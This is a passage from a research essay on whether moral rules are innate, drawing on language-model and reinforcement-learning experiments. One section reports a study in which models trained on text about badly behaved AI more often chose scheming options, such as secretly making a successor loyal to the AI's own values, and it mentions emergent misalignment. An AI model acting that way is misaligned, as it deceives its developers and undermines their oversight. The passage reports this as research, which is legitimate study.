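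None of these results shows that models distinguish means from side effects, because the footbridge case also involves pushing someone. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the difference between the cases to what models have learned about how people describe the use of personal force, possibly strengthened by post-training. Models have no bodily reluctance to push anyone, so their answers show that a system can reproduce the human ranking without human feelings. But the people who wrote the training text had those feelings, so the answers do little to settle the dispute between Prinz and Hauser about the role of emotion.

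The two loop cases would be a better test, since the bystander throws a switch in both. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger set of dilemmas that allows such comparisons. Each dilemma has eight versions, which independently vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits.

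Even a clear difference between those versions would not show how a model had learned it. GPT-5.5 justified pulling the lever partly by saying that the worker was not a means "in the same direct way as in some other trolley variants". The prompt described only one case, so the model was evidently drawing on the literature about trolley problems. Madur thinks all five models were almost certainly trained on text about these cases.

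### The text already contains adult morality

Models do more than repeat moral passages from their training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 26,000 responses to moral questions with the text used in training and found only about 3% verbatim overlap. But a search for identical wording cannot detect a principle that a model learned from that text and applied in different words. For example, a model could learn that it is wrong to use people merely as means, then apply that principle to a new case without quoting any passage.

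A model could still learn moral distinctions if every mention of trolleys were deleted from its training text, because novels, court rulings and advice columns also explain why intentions matter and who was to blame. Psychology papers even report which verdicts most people give.

The amount of text models learn from and how openly it discusses moral distinctions give them an unfair advantage over children. The fact that morally competent adults wrote the text doesn't itself make the comparison unfair, since children also learn from such adults. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about what an individual child can learn from other people's words and behavior, not whether a community without innate moral biases could have invented morality. If people do have such biases, the biases have shaped what they write, and a model can pick up the results without having the biases itself.

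The models' moral judgments also don't always match those of people who speak the language of the question. Farid and colleagues compared 13 models' judgments with those of native speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English and only 0.32 in Hindi. They may have applied moral patterns from their mostly English training data or understood Hindi less well, neither of which is a problem for children raised in Hindi-speaking families.

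Ordinary models therefore show that a learner without built-in moral rules can pick up broad moral distinctions, given enough text. They do not show what a child could learn from a few years of scoldings, apologies and quarrels over toys. To test that, researchers have to control the model's training text.

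## Training models on controlled data to study values

Several teams have trained language models on text they selected or altered, and the models' answers to questions about values changed with the text. None of these teams set out to test moral nativism, and most of their models were trained on at least a thousand times as many words as a child hears by age five. Their experiments still show which parts of a moral ablation experiment are feasible and what is likely to go wrong.

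### Stories about AI

A model that has read a lot about treacherous computers might behave treacherously when someone tells it that it is a computer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text, and the researchers varied only what it read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
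- For the filtered model, the team removed most discussion of AI, including stories about villains such as the computer HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the documents, which the team replaced with repeats of others.
- Two more models read the unfiltered text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of new documents, roughly 1% of the total. In one model's documents AI systems behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly.

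Other AI models wrote the new documents, which included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters. The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The new documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles about AI safety, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

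The table shows how often each model chose the worse action. The last two columns give results on the article questions after all four models received the same post-training.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training, no role given | After post-training, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 31% |
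| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 27% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 12% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The good examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it.

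The other differences are harder to interpret, because a model that answered at random would choose the worse action 50% of the time. The researchers presented every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would also score 50%. The unfiltered model favored the first answer more than the others did, and its 45% may partly reflect this. The 51% in the third row could be the result of random answers. Another model, which was trained on bad examples only at the very end of pretraining, chose the worse action 74% of the time, which is better evidence that such examples do harm.

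The team could afford to train each model only once, at about $35,000 a run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, though almost certainly not the fall from 45% to 9%.

### Did the effects last?

Most of the benefit of the good examples remained after post-training. The effect of filtering shrank by an amount that depended on the prompt. Before post-training, the filtered model chose the worse action 14 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one. Afterwards, the gap was 4 points when the prompt gave the model no role and 10 points when the prompt identified the model as an AI assistant.

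Oddly, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. But models that were given the bad examples only late in pretraining stayed worse than the unfiltered model. What a model learns early can evidently change the effect of later training, though not always in the expected direction.

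### What kind of learning was this?

Filtering the training data served as a rough ablation experiment. It removed most of the direct evidence about how AI systems behave, yet the filtered model still chose the better action 69% of the time. The model may have relied on training text about people, since the worse action sometimes involved deceiving someone, as in the example about the successor.

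However, the researchers did not remove any text about human morality. They say their test measures how a model expects an "AI assistant" to behave. A model could learn that AI assistants are honest, much as it learns that butlers are polite, without learning anything new about what is right. The extra documents also had little effect on a standard personality test, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in other ways too.

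The team also tried teaching through fiction by rewriting public-domain books, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents, possibly because most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, or because a fairly small model could not apply a lesson about friendship to a decision about its successor. The documents also had an advantage because they described the situations in many of the test questions. Still, the result is a reason for caution when planning a moral ablation experiment with small models, because much of the indirect evidence in children's text comes from stories.

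### Models that have read only old text

Another way to control what a model learns about values is to train it only on text from before a certain date. The largest such project with a modern control is talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design, number of parameters and amount of computation.

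The modern twin does better on standard tests of language and knowledge. About half of the gap disappears when the team leaves out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Part of the rest probably comes from errors in transcribing scanned pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised that figure to about 70%.

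These differences would complicate a moral comparison, because a model with poor reading comprehension may also make poor moral judgments. Levine and colleagues did not report how the twins answer moral questions, although the talkie-lm model notes recommend the pair for controlled comparisons.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured moral difference, between talkie and GPT-5.5. The researchers turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband can already support the household, and had each model complete them with a verdict and a reason. The models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 topics, which included contraception, the death penalty, spanking and same-sex relations. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that "differences of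 race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

The models' disagreement on five sixths of the topics can't be generalized to morality as a whole, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested topics from more than 400 candidates. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable than talkie and has had modern post-training, so the two aren't closely matched. In 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5 declined to take a side, so the researchers restricted it to two possible answers. Talkie agreed with the majority on five of the eight topics that the researchers checked against the oldest available Gallup polls, from 1936 to 1969, so it is an imperfect guide to what people thought at the time. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that talkie is only modestly good at imitating the style of a particular decade.

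Ranke-4B is a family of models from the University of Zurich. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) states that such models reproduce the "normative judgments" of their period more reliably than modern models with historical prompts, but gives no scores. A family with several cutoffs could show when a moral view changed in print, which a single pair of models cannot.

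Most nativists could accept that a model's answers about married women's work depend on its training text, because they expect cultures to differ on such matters. Those who believe in moral parameters can explain the differences as different settings of those parameters. It would be more interesting to know which distinctions stay the same when the training text changes.

Talkie would be especially useful for testing the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, so talkie's training data should not mention it. If talkie judged the two loop cases differently, it could not simply be copying the philosophers who invented them. It could still have learned the distinction from Catholic theologians, who discussed double effect for centuries, or from judges, who have long had to decide what defendants intended.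 And since talkie was trained on several thousand times as many words as a child hears, its success would be weak evidence of what a child could learn.

### How later text gets back in

A strict cutoff date does not keep all later writing out of the training data. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a later editor may add an introduction to an old one. Levine and colleagues used a program to detect anachronisms, but their model, talkie, still learned some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

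Post-training can bring back modern values even more directly. To turn talkie into a chatbot, the team first trained it on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged its answers, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, held conversations with it for further training. The team warns that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. An earlier version came out of this process writing in bulleted lists, like a modern website. Training that changes a model's style can presumably change its moral opinions too.

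Luo and colleagues reduced the problem for TypewriterLM, a model that learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Each answer in its post-training could use only words and numerals from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the". A modern model ranked a pool of candidate examples, the team kept the top thousand, and Claude Opus wrote the questions for them. The historical model then learned to write questions for nearly 288,000 more answers. This method keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but the modern model's preferences could still have affected which examples were kept.

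The simplest solution for a moral ablation experiment is to skip post-training and test the base model, because the ratings or example answers used in post-training could restore the distinction the researchers removed.

Researchers would also need to check their filter with a method that does not depend on it. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840 and dated the books by the first dynasty name near the start of each. The resulting collection mostly ended in 1644 but also contained works by twentieth-century authors, because the program had mistaken the surname Liang for the ancient Liang dynasty. After Liu thoroughly repaired the filter, the terms it looked for had almost disappeared, but this showed only that the filter had run. By searching for other signs of later writing, Liu found at least four whole books that seemed to date from after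 1840, as well as 2,741 notes that an editor had added to a medical text in 1924.

### The missing moral experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on about as much data as a child gets, removes one kind of evidence for a moral rule, and tests whether the model still learns the rule. PoSH-Bench did this for grammar and could serve as a template. The best rule to start with is the one nativists cite most, that causing harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

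The training text could resemble that of PoSH-Bench, with 10 to 50 million words of transcribed speech, film subtitles and simple stories. Alternatively, small models could be trained on detailed recordings of individual children's language input, as described in *Baby Scale* (2026). This would let researchers compare what models learn from different families. However, no single child's recordings are complete, and they would contain few moral examples.

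Deciding what to remove is the hard part. In the grammar experiment, a program could recognize the relevant sentences by their structure, but moral evidence has no fixed structure. Most of it is also ambiguous, such as parents' anger at a girl who shoves her brother aside to reach a toy. Removing every such episode would leave a model with almost no evidence about morality.

Researchers should therefore remove only the passages that could teach a learner to tell the correct rule from a simpler one. Take a rule against harming people as a means and a simpler rule against rough contact:

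| What a girl does | Harm is | Does she touch the boy? | If an adult judges the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drags a boy into a doorway so that the closing door will hit him and stay open | a means | yes | keep the passage |
| Knocks a boy over while running through a doorway | a side effect | yes | remove it |
| Tricks a boy into standing where the closing door will hit him and stay open | a means | no | remove it |
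| Pushes a door open, knowing that it will bump a boy | a side effect | no | keep it |

The researchers should remove explicit statements of the rule, such as "You can't use your brother like that," and the passages for which the two rules give different results, since these would show a learner which rule is right. In the two kinds of passage that remain, both rules give the same result. Adults are angrier when the girl drags the boy than when she opens the door, and a learner cannot tell whether this is because she used him or because she grabbed him.

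A third rule, against using people *by touching them*, would also fit all the remaining data, and Nichols's size principle favors it. A learner that adopted this rule would not object to the trick.

### What indirect evidence would remain?

Plenty of relevant text would remain after this filtering. People would still explain their actions with phrases such as "so that" and "because I wanted", and a model could learn from these to distinguish what someone's plan requires from its side effects. Adults would still ask "Did you mean to?" and excuse accidents. Children would still be told to ask before borrowing something, which might suggest that using a person without permission is wrong too.

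Some passages are hard to classify. "You only played with me to get my bike" is a complaint about being used, but nobody was physically harmed. A sensible solution is to filter the data at several strengths. The mildest filter would remove only explicit statements of the rule, a stronger one would also remove the diagnostic episodes, and the strongest would also remove complaints about tricks and false friendship. If a model still learned the rule under the mildest filter but not under the strongest, researchers would know roughly which evidence it had used.

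Any keyword search would miss some of these passages. A large language model could label each one by who was hurt, whether the plan required the harm, whether there was contact, and whether anyone passed judgment. It should only produce labels, as in Liu's project, so that none of its own writing enters the training text.

People would then need to check the labels, and random checks would not be enough. Fifty million words is 500,000 passages of 100 words each. If readers checked 3,000 random passages from the filtered text and found none that were diagnostic, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were. That could still leave as many as 500 diagnostic passages, and a child who heard one a week would hear only about 260 by age five.

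A better check would be to hide known examples in the text before filtering. Suppose the filter caught 95 of 100 hidden examples and also removed 400 real ones. The text would have contained about 400 / 0.95 ≈ 421 real ones, so about 21 would remain. The estimate depends on the hidden examples being as hard to spot as the real ones, so different people who don't know how the filter works should write them.

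### The test stories

The minimal pairs should use words that appear often in the training text, and the two stories in each pair should have the same outcome. Here is a child's version of the two loop cases:

> A cart was rolling toward five children. Anna turned it toward Tom, who was standing in front of some mud. She knew it would hit him. She also knew that Tom would stop it.

The matching story ends with the sentence "She also knew that mud would stop it." In both stories, Anna acts the same way, foresees the same injury and saves the same children, but her plan depends on the cart hitting Tom only in the original.

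Changing even one word could affect the result for the wrong reason. A model might give a more negative verdict after "Tom" than after "mud" just because people are blamed more often than mud. To correct for this, researchers could write another pair in which the cart hits hay instead of Tom, and either hay or mud stops the cart in the last sentence.

For each story, they would add "What Anna did was" and calculate

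s = log P("bad") − log P("okay")

A higher s means a more negative verdict. The measure of the moral distinction would then be

D = (s when Tom stops the cart − s when mud does) − (s when hay stops the cart − s when mud does)

where the cart hits Tom in both stories in the left-hand bracket and hits hay in both stories in the right-hand one. Suppose the scores were 1.2 and 0.7 with Tom, and −0.9 and −1.1 with hay. D would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The model would judge the use of Tom more harshly by 0.3, after subtracting the effect of naming what stopped the cart.

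Hay is not a perfect substitute for Tom, so the test needs many varied stories. Some should involve no physical contact. For example, a girl might shout *so that* a boy will cry and distract the teacher, or shout to call the teacher while *knowing that* the boy will cry. Others should pair both means and side effects with both touching and not touching, as in the table above, to show which of the three rules a model has learned.

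The wording of the final question matters too. Liga and colleagues examined features (patterns of activity inside a model) that seemed to respond to moral content. Most of them were responding to the words "is morally" instead. Their average activity was 0.096 when a neutral phrase came before "is morally", but only 0.007 when a moral phrase came before "is typically". Both stories in a pair should therefore end with the same words, and researchers should repeat the test with several endings.

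They also need to check that the model can follow the stories. If it cannot complete "The cart stopped because it hit" correctly, its judgment of Anna is not useful evidence. The experiment may well fail here, because models trained on so little text make mistakes even with some basic grammar. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely, so small models may do particularly badly on moral judgments.

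### Which people should the models match?

The test should not require a model to condemn Anna every time, because people do not. In the web survey by Hauser and colleagues, approval of the two loop cases differed by only 17 percentage points, and a later experiment found no reliable difference. A model that always distinguished the two cases would be less like people than one that usually did.

Existing results are not a good enough standard for comparison. The loop studies tested adults, and the reports about three-year-olds concern the switch and footbridge cases, which also involve pushing. Researchers should first try the new stories on adults and on children aged about four to eight, perhaps with pictures for the youngest. If the true difference were as large as in the web survey, they would need about 120 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 500 per version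 if the difference were half as large.

Researchers should test people on the new stories before training any models. If people do not judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument has nothing to explain in this case, and the rest of the experiment is unnecessary. If adults make the distinction but six-year-olds do not, the models can be trained on more words than a five-year-old hears.

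Comparing results story by story would be more informative than comparing averages, because a model and a group of children might both distinguish the two kinds of harm in 60% of the pairs, but not the same pairs. The models should also take a simpler test, on whether deliberate harm deserves more blame than an accident. Children come to rely more on intentions between about ages four and eight, and the training text should contain plenty of evidence for this rule. If a network cannot learn it, its results on double effect are unlikely to be informative.

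### Which models should researchers train?

Training one model on the filtered text would not be enough, because its answers could have many causes. A useful set would include models trained on:

- the full child-scale text, to see whether the network can learn the rule when the diagnostic passages are present at their natural rate
- the text without the diagnostic passages, which is the main test
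- the text without an equal number of other passages about right and wrong, to see whether losing *any* moral evidence has the same effect
- the filtered text plus a few hundred clear examples of the rule, to see whether the network can learn it at all from this amount of text
- the filtered text plus the same examples with the verdicts reversed, so that adults condemn side effects more than means
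- text without any judgments of people's conduct, to see whether something other than moral evidence produces the result.

The reversed examples test the network's inductive bias. If it learns the reversed rule as quickly as the human one, it probably has no built-in preference for the human rule. If it learns the human rule much faster, its design may partly explain its success elsewhere. However, the reversed examples would conflict with any remaining indirect evidence for the human rule, so researchers should repeat the comparison in an invented setting where nothing else favors either rule.

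Networks of this size take little compute to train, so researchers need not rely on a single run. Yedetore and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind on speech to children, and an experiment on moral learning should use at least as many. Researchers should also publish their stories, filter and predictions before they see the results. Otherwise, with several rules, filter strengths and amounts of text to choose from, they could easily find one combination that favored either side.

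### What would the results mean?

The main comparison is between the full text and the text without diagnostic passages:

| With the full text, the model | Without the diagnostic passages, it | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| learns the rule | learns the rule | Indirect evidence can be enough. |
| learns the rule | fails | The model needs diagnostic examples. |
| fails | fails | The text or the network lacks something that children have. |
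| fails | learns the rule | The result is probably due to chance or a faulty test. |

The best outcome for empiricists would be for the network to learn this rule without the diagnostic passages. If the reversed examples also revealed no special bias in the network, this result would refute the claim that no general-purpose learner could get the rule from the ambiguous evidence that children receive. A nativist could still hold that children are born with the rule, but would need evidence from children to show it.

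If the model learned the rule only from the full text, the result would be closer to a defeat for nativism than the victory many people would call it. If the full text contained about as many diagnostic passages as children hear, then children have the evidence they need, and premise 4 of the moral argument is false. The result would help nativists only if the text contained *more* such passages than children hear, which is possible because novelists and screenwriters often write about schemers. The experiment cannot settle which is true without counts of such passages in what adults say to children, and those counts are missing.

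Failure in both conditions would give nativists only weak support. If the model also failed the comprehension questions, or failed to learn the rule from several hundred clear examples, the problem would lie in the network. The best result for nativists would be a model that understood the stories, learned that accidents deserve less blame, and learned the rule about means only from the added examples. That would suggest that the natural text does not contain enough evidence about this rule, but children might still get the missing evidence from something other than words.

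The actual results would probably be less tidy. A model might object when Anna drags someone into the cart's path but not when she tricks him into standing there, in which case it would have learned the narrow rule that the size principle predicts. Whether this counted as failure would depend on how humans judged the same cases. If children also minded the trick less than the dragging, the model would have reproduced their judgments, and double effect would be the wrong description of what they know.

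Another model might learn the rule from 100 million words but not from 10 million. If children know the rule by age four, they would be learning more from each example than the model does. The reason could be an innate moral bias or a better memory. If children learn it at ten, the model's slow progress would not count against empiricism.

A model could also learn the distinction only in some settings, for instance in stories about pushing and hiding but not in stories about lying. Learners often begin with rules about particular words, as the networks in the question-forming experiments did. Researchers could check for this by leaving out every added example of one kind, such as tricks, and testing whether the model still applied the distinction to that kind.

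### What the text leaves out

A text-only model never gets pushed, and it never tricks a brother or has anyone get angry with it for doing so. Children also experience being used and being bumped as victims, and the two may feel different to them long before anyone comments on either.

Researchers could insert notes such as "Adam cries" or "Mother frowns" into the text wherever a recording supports them, and train one set of models with the notes and another without. If the notes helped the models learn the rule, this would show that other people's reactions carry information about it that a general-purpose learner can use.

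The notes would still just give the network more words to predict. A newborn who hears another baby cry becomes upset, but a network that reads "Adam cries" only adjusts its predictions about what comes next. Training on annotated text can't test whether a learner needs to care about the crying. That test would require a learner that acts, affects others, and has some built-in reaction to what happens to them.

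## Reward-learning agents and the role of innate drives

Reinforcement learning can produce a learner, called an agent, that acts and has built-in reactions. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. At first it acts at random. When an action brings more reward than the agent predicted, the training program makes that action more likely in similar situations, and when it brings less, the program makes it less likely. The agent gradually learns to behave in ways that bring a lot of reward in the long run. The designer decides what to reward before the agent has learned anything, so in a simulated animal the reward works like innate drives such as hunger and pain.

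Reward-learning agents are more useful for studying moral motivation than moral competence, because their behavior depends on their rewards, however much they know. Nativists and empiricists disagree about how much of people's concern for others comes from drives they are born with.

### Can genes specify values?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who study AI alignment, think that innate drives are fairly simple and that human values come mostly from experience. In their "shard theory", a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person values the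 friendship, even though they had no innate drive concerning friendship.

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives the main argument for this view. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People learn concepts such as death, family and cheating during their lives.
2. Nobody could predict before birth which brain cells will come to represent a particular concept.
3. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that responds whenever they think about death.
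4. Genes cannot do this, because they have no fixed place to connect the circuit to.
5. Genes can connect circuits to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, for example, are in predictable places. An innate circuit could therefore respond to cute faces.
6. So most values that involve abstract concepts must grow out of simpler innate rewards and experience.

Turner compares this to making an AI value trees. Before training, a programmer doesn't know which parts of the network will represent trees, so they cannot write code that rewards the AI for thinking there are more of them.

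People who are born blind use large areas of the brain differently from sighted people, yet they care about others just the same. This weakens the suggestion that genes could locate concepts because they usually form in roughly the same places in everyone's brain. Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8% after discussing the argument with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3%.

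Readers of the essay suggested several ways around the problem. A crude innate detector could help the brain learn a more precise one, as when a chick follows the first large moving thing it sees and then learns what its mother looks like. Turner answered that this works only because the chick can see its mother, whereas nobody can see cheating as directly. Another reader argued that older parts of the brain regulated hunger, fear and sex before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex learns to predict those bodily states. On this view, the thought of an armed stranger can set off an ancient fear response without any gene for recognizing weapons. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this mechanism, but wanted evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

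*The heritability of human values* uses research on genetic differences between people to argue against shard theory. Turner has responded to similar objections by pointing out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution probably did not build in mathematics. Genes could affect both values and mathematical ability by changing how people learn. A reply to the critique roughly estimates that describing the brain's innate rewards might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions.

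If Turner is right, the argument also counts against innate moral rules. A built-in aversion to using people as means would need a circuit that recognizes when someone is being used. But moral nativists dispute that people learn concepts such as agent, goal and cause from scratch. If people are born with these concepts, genes might be able to connect a drive to them. Turner thinks the conclusion could hold even if some of the cortex has innate content, but the argument is much stronger if people learn these concepts.

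Shard theory is therefore close to empiricism, though it accepts innate rewards and innate ways of learning. Pope explicitly rejects the idea that people are born blank slates.

### Byrnes's case for social drives

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees that people learn nearly all their concepts from scratch. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex and striatum, and a part with specific innate wiring, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part contains dozens of drives, according to *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025). Byrnes thinks that some of these drives are specifically social and that researchers should find out exactly how their circuits work.

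His main example is the desire to feel liked or admired. The argument in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) has five main steps:

1. People want others to like them even when it brings no practical benefit. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.
2. Children show this desire very early, and it seems to exist in every culture. Its strength varies between people, as sensitivity to pain does, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. This looks more like an innate drive than a learned strategy.
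3. In rodents, groups of cells in the hypothalamus control innate social reactions, so people may have similar cells.
4. Learning alone cannot explain the desire, because a learning process needs a reward or error signal to learn from.
5. So an innate circuit must provide a signal when someone seems to like us.

An empiricist can dispute whether the desire for approval is innate. From birth, other people's approval tends to come with food, comfort and attention. A child could learn to value approval for that reason and go on valuing it when it brings nothing else, much as people do with money. The signal in step 4 could then come from drives that are not social. The differences between people do not settle whether the desire is innate, because learned skills vary too.

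Byrnes also has to explain how an innate circuit could recognize liking. An insult may be a remark about politics that only someone who knows the speaker would find insulting, and genes cannot contain a list of such remarks. He proposes that crude innate detectors train more flexible ones. In baby geese, for example, an innate detector responds between 13 and 16 hours after hatching to anything that looks vaguely like a mother, such as a boot or a box. Another circuit learns what that object looks like and then stops learning, and the gosling follows the object from then on.

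For human feelings, the proposed mechanism is more complicated. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact, and briefly turn a person's attention away from their own body. The parts of the brain that have learned to recognize the person's own pleasure and distress then respond to what someone else seems to feel. An innate circuit turns this response into a reward, which in simplified form is

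r = f × a × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, a is how important the encounter feels, and f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If a friend is in distress, with f = 0.5, a = 2 and p = −1, the reward is −1, and the sight is painful. If an enemy is in distress and f is −0.5, the reward is +1, which is schadenfreude. The same circuit could produce the desire to be liked, because people who make eye contact with us are usually thinking about us at that moment. We would then find it rewarding when they seem pleased with us.

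Byrnes is confident about the division of the brain but much less confident about this circuit, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. The 2026 version of the paper still presents it as a sketch, and nobody has identified the cells that would implement it.

The drives Byrnes describes are social but not specifically moral. In *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025), Alice wants pizza for dinner and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Because Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice's brain starts to treat her as an enemy, and punishing her becomes attractive. Such a drive could make people angry at thieves, but also at anyone who disagrees with them about dinner. Byrnes is therefore a nativist about social drives, but can still be an empiricist about the moral rules that these drives help people learn. He and Turner agree that genes cannot directly attach rewards to most learned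 concepts, and disagree mainly about how specialized the innate rewards are.

### Taboos about berries

Simulations can show what agents learn when given particular built-in rewards. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to follow rules and to punish others for breaking them. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, moved around a simulated world eating berries of various colors, worth four points each. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to get only one point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which one had poisoned it.

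Agents could also zap one another. This normally cost the attacker 20 points and the victim 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- There were no taboos.
- Pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed color, which only the others could see, and whoever zapped it gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
- Pink berries and one kind of harmless berry were both taboo. The researchers call the extra taboo a "silly rule".

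The agents learned to avoid the poison only when pink berries were taboo, because a zap came soon after the offense and took away nearly nine berries' worth of points. They learned faster when a "silly rule" also made a harmless act taboo. For part of the training, groups with this rule also earned more in total, even though they used points to punish the harmless act. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with each of the two sets of taboos and divided the training into ten periods. The advantage in total earnings was clear in the fourth and fifth periods and weaker in the sixth.

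The silly rule seems to have helped by giving agents more offenders to practice on. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whatever the offense, but agents have to learn separately which berries to avoid. Once they had become good at punishing, agents that broke a taboo were reliably punished, and they stopped breaking taboos. The researchers also tested agents alone in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were slower to eat the poisonous berry and quicker to zap the offender.

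Pointless rules may not help a child in the same way. Every agent in the simulation started with no experience, so the whole group needed practice at punishing, but a child grows up among adults who already know how to enforce rules.

Although the agents began with no concept of a rule or a punishment, they had a built-in reward for punishing anyone the group had marked. The researchers acknowledge that they supplied this "hefty reward" themselves and did not show that it would evolve. The reward amounts to an innate drive to enforce rules of any kind, moral or not, so the agents support empiricism less than they may seem to. Three-year-olds who protest when a puppet plays a made-up game wrongly may have a similar drive, or may have learned to enjoy correcting others.

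### Newcomers who do not know the rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out an unfamiliar community's rules. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, with a task such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other characters follow one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X for one step. After 200 steps, the model has to apply what it has learned in new situations, some in a different building, where the shortest route always breaks the rule.

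The best model completed its whole task without a violation in 55.3% of the tests. Models sometimes changed their behavior after receiving an X themselves, but they learned little from watching others obey or get punished, and extra training hardly improved this. Children seem much better at learning by watching, since three-year-olds will treat something they have seen an adult do once as a rule. Training on an enormous amount of text about human rules had not made the models good at learning new ones by observation. However, the models may simply have had trouble keeping track of a room full of moving characters, so the result does not show that people need an innate moral bias to learn rules this way.

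The test's formal definition of reward also shows how knowing a rule differs from having a reason to follow it:

reward = reward for the task − λ × sanction

The sanction is 1 if the newcomer breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose joining the zigzag queue wastes three points' worth of time. An agent that maximizes its reward will queue if λ is 5 but push in if λ is 2, however well it understands the rule.

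### Moral gridworlds

In 2020, the philosopher Julia Haas proposed studying moral learning in "moral gridworlds", simple simulated worlds in which agents learn to respond to moral considerations. Her main example is an agent that plays the ultimatum game and has to trade off profit against fairness.

A small calculation shows how a built-in concern for fairness could work. Suppose an agent divides ten coins and offers x of them, up to five, to another player. Its reward is the money it keeps, minus β times the gap between the two shares:

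reward = (10 − x) − β(10 − 2x)

If β is 0.4, each extra coin the agent offers reduces its reward by 0.2, so it learns to offer as little as the other player will accept. If β is 0.6, each extra coin increases its reward by 0.2, so it learns to split the money equally.

An agent with no concern for fairness would also learn to offer five coins if the other players refused anything less, so these offers alone would not show which agent had the drive. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, researchers could move them to a world where everyone accepts any offer and let them keep learning. The selfish agent would offer less and less, while the agent with β = 0.6 would keep splitting the money equally.

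*AMULED* (2026) includes an even simpler case. An agent has to cross a grid to fetch milk as quickly as possible, passing crying and sleeping babies on the way. When the agent gets rewards only for reaching the milk, it learns to ignore the babies. Its behavior changes when it also gets a bonus for going to a crying baby and a penalty for disturbing a sleeping one. The world is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the reward.

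### How to test for innate drives

In *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022), the human brain is treated as a reward learner, and the question is which values it would develop if its innate rewards or its experiences were different. Researchers could ask this about artificial agents by placing them in the same simulated community with different built-in rewards:

- One group would have rewards only for food and safety.
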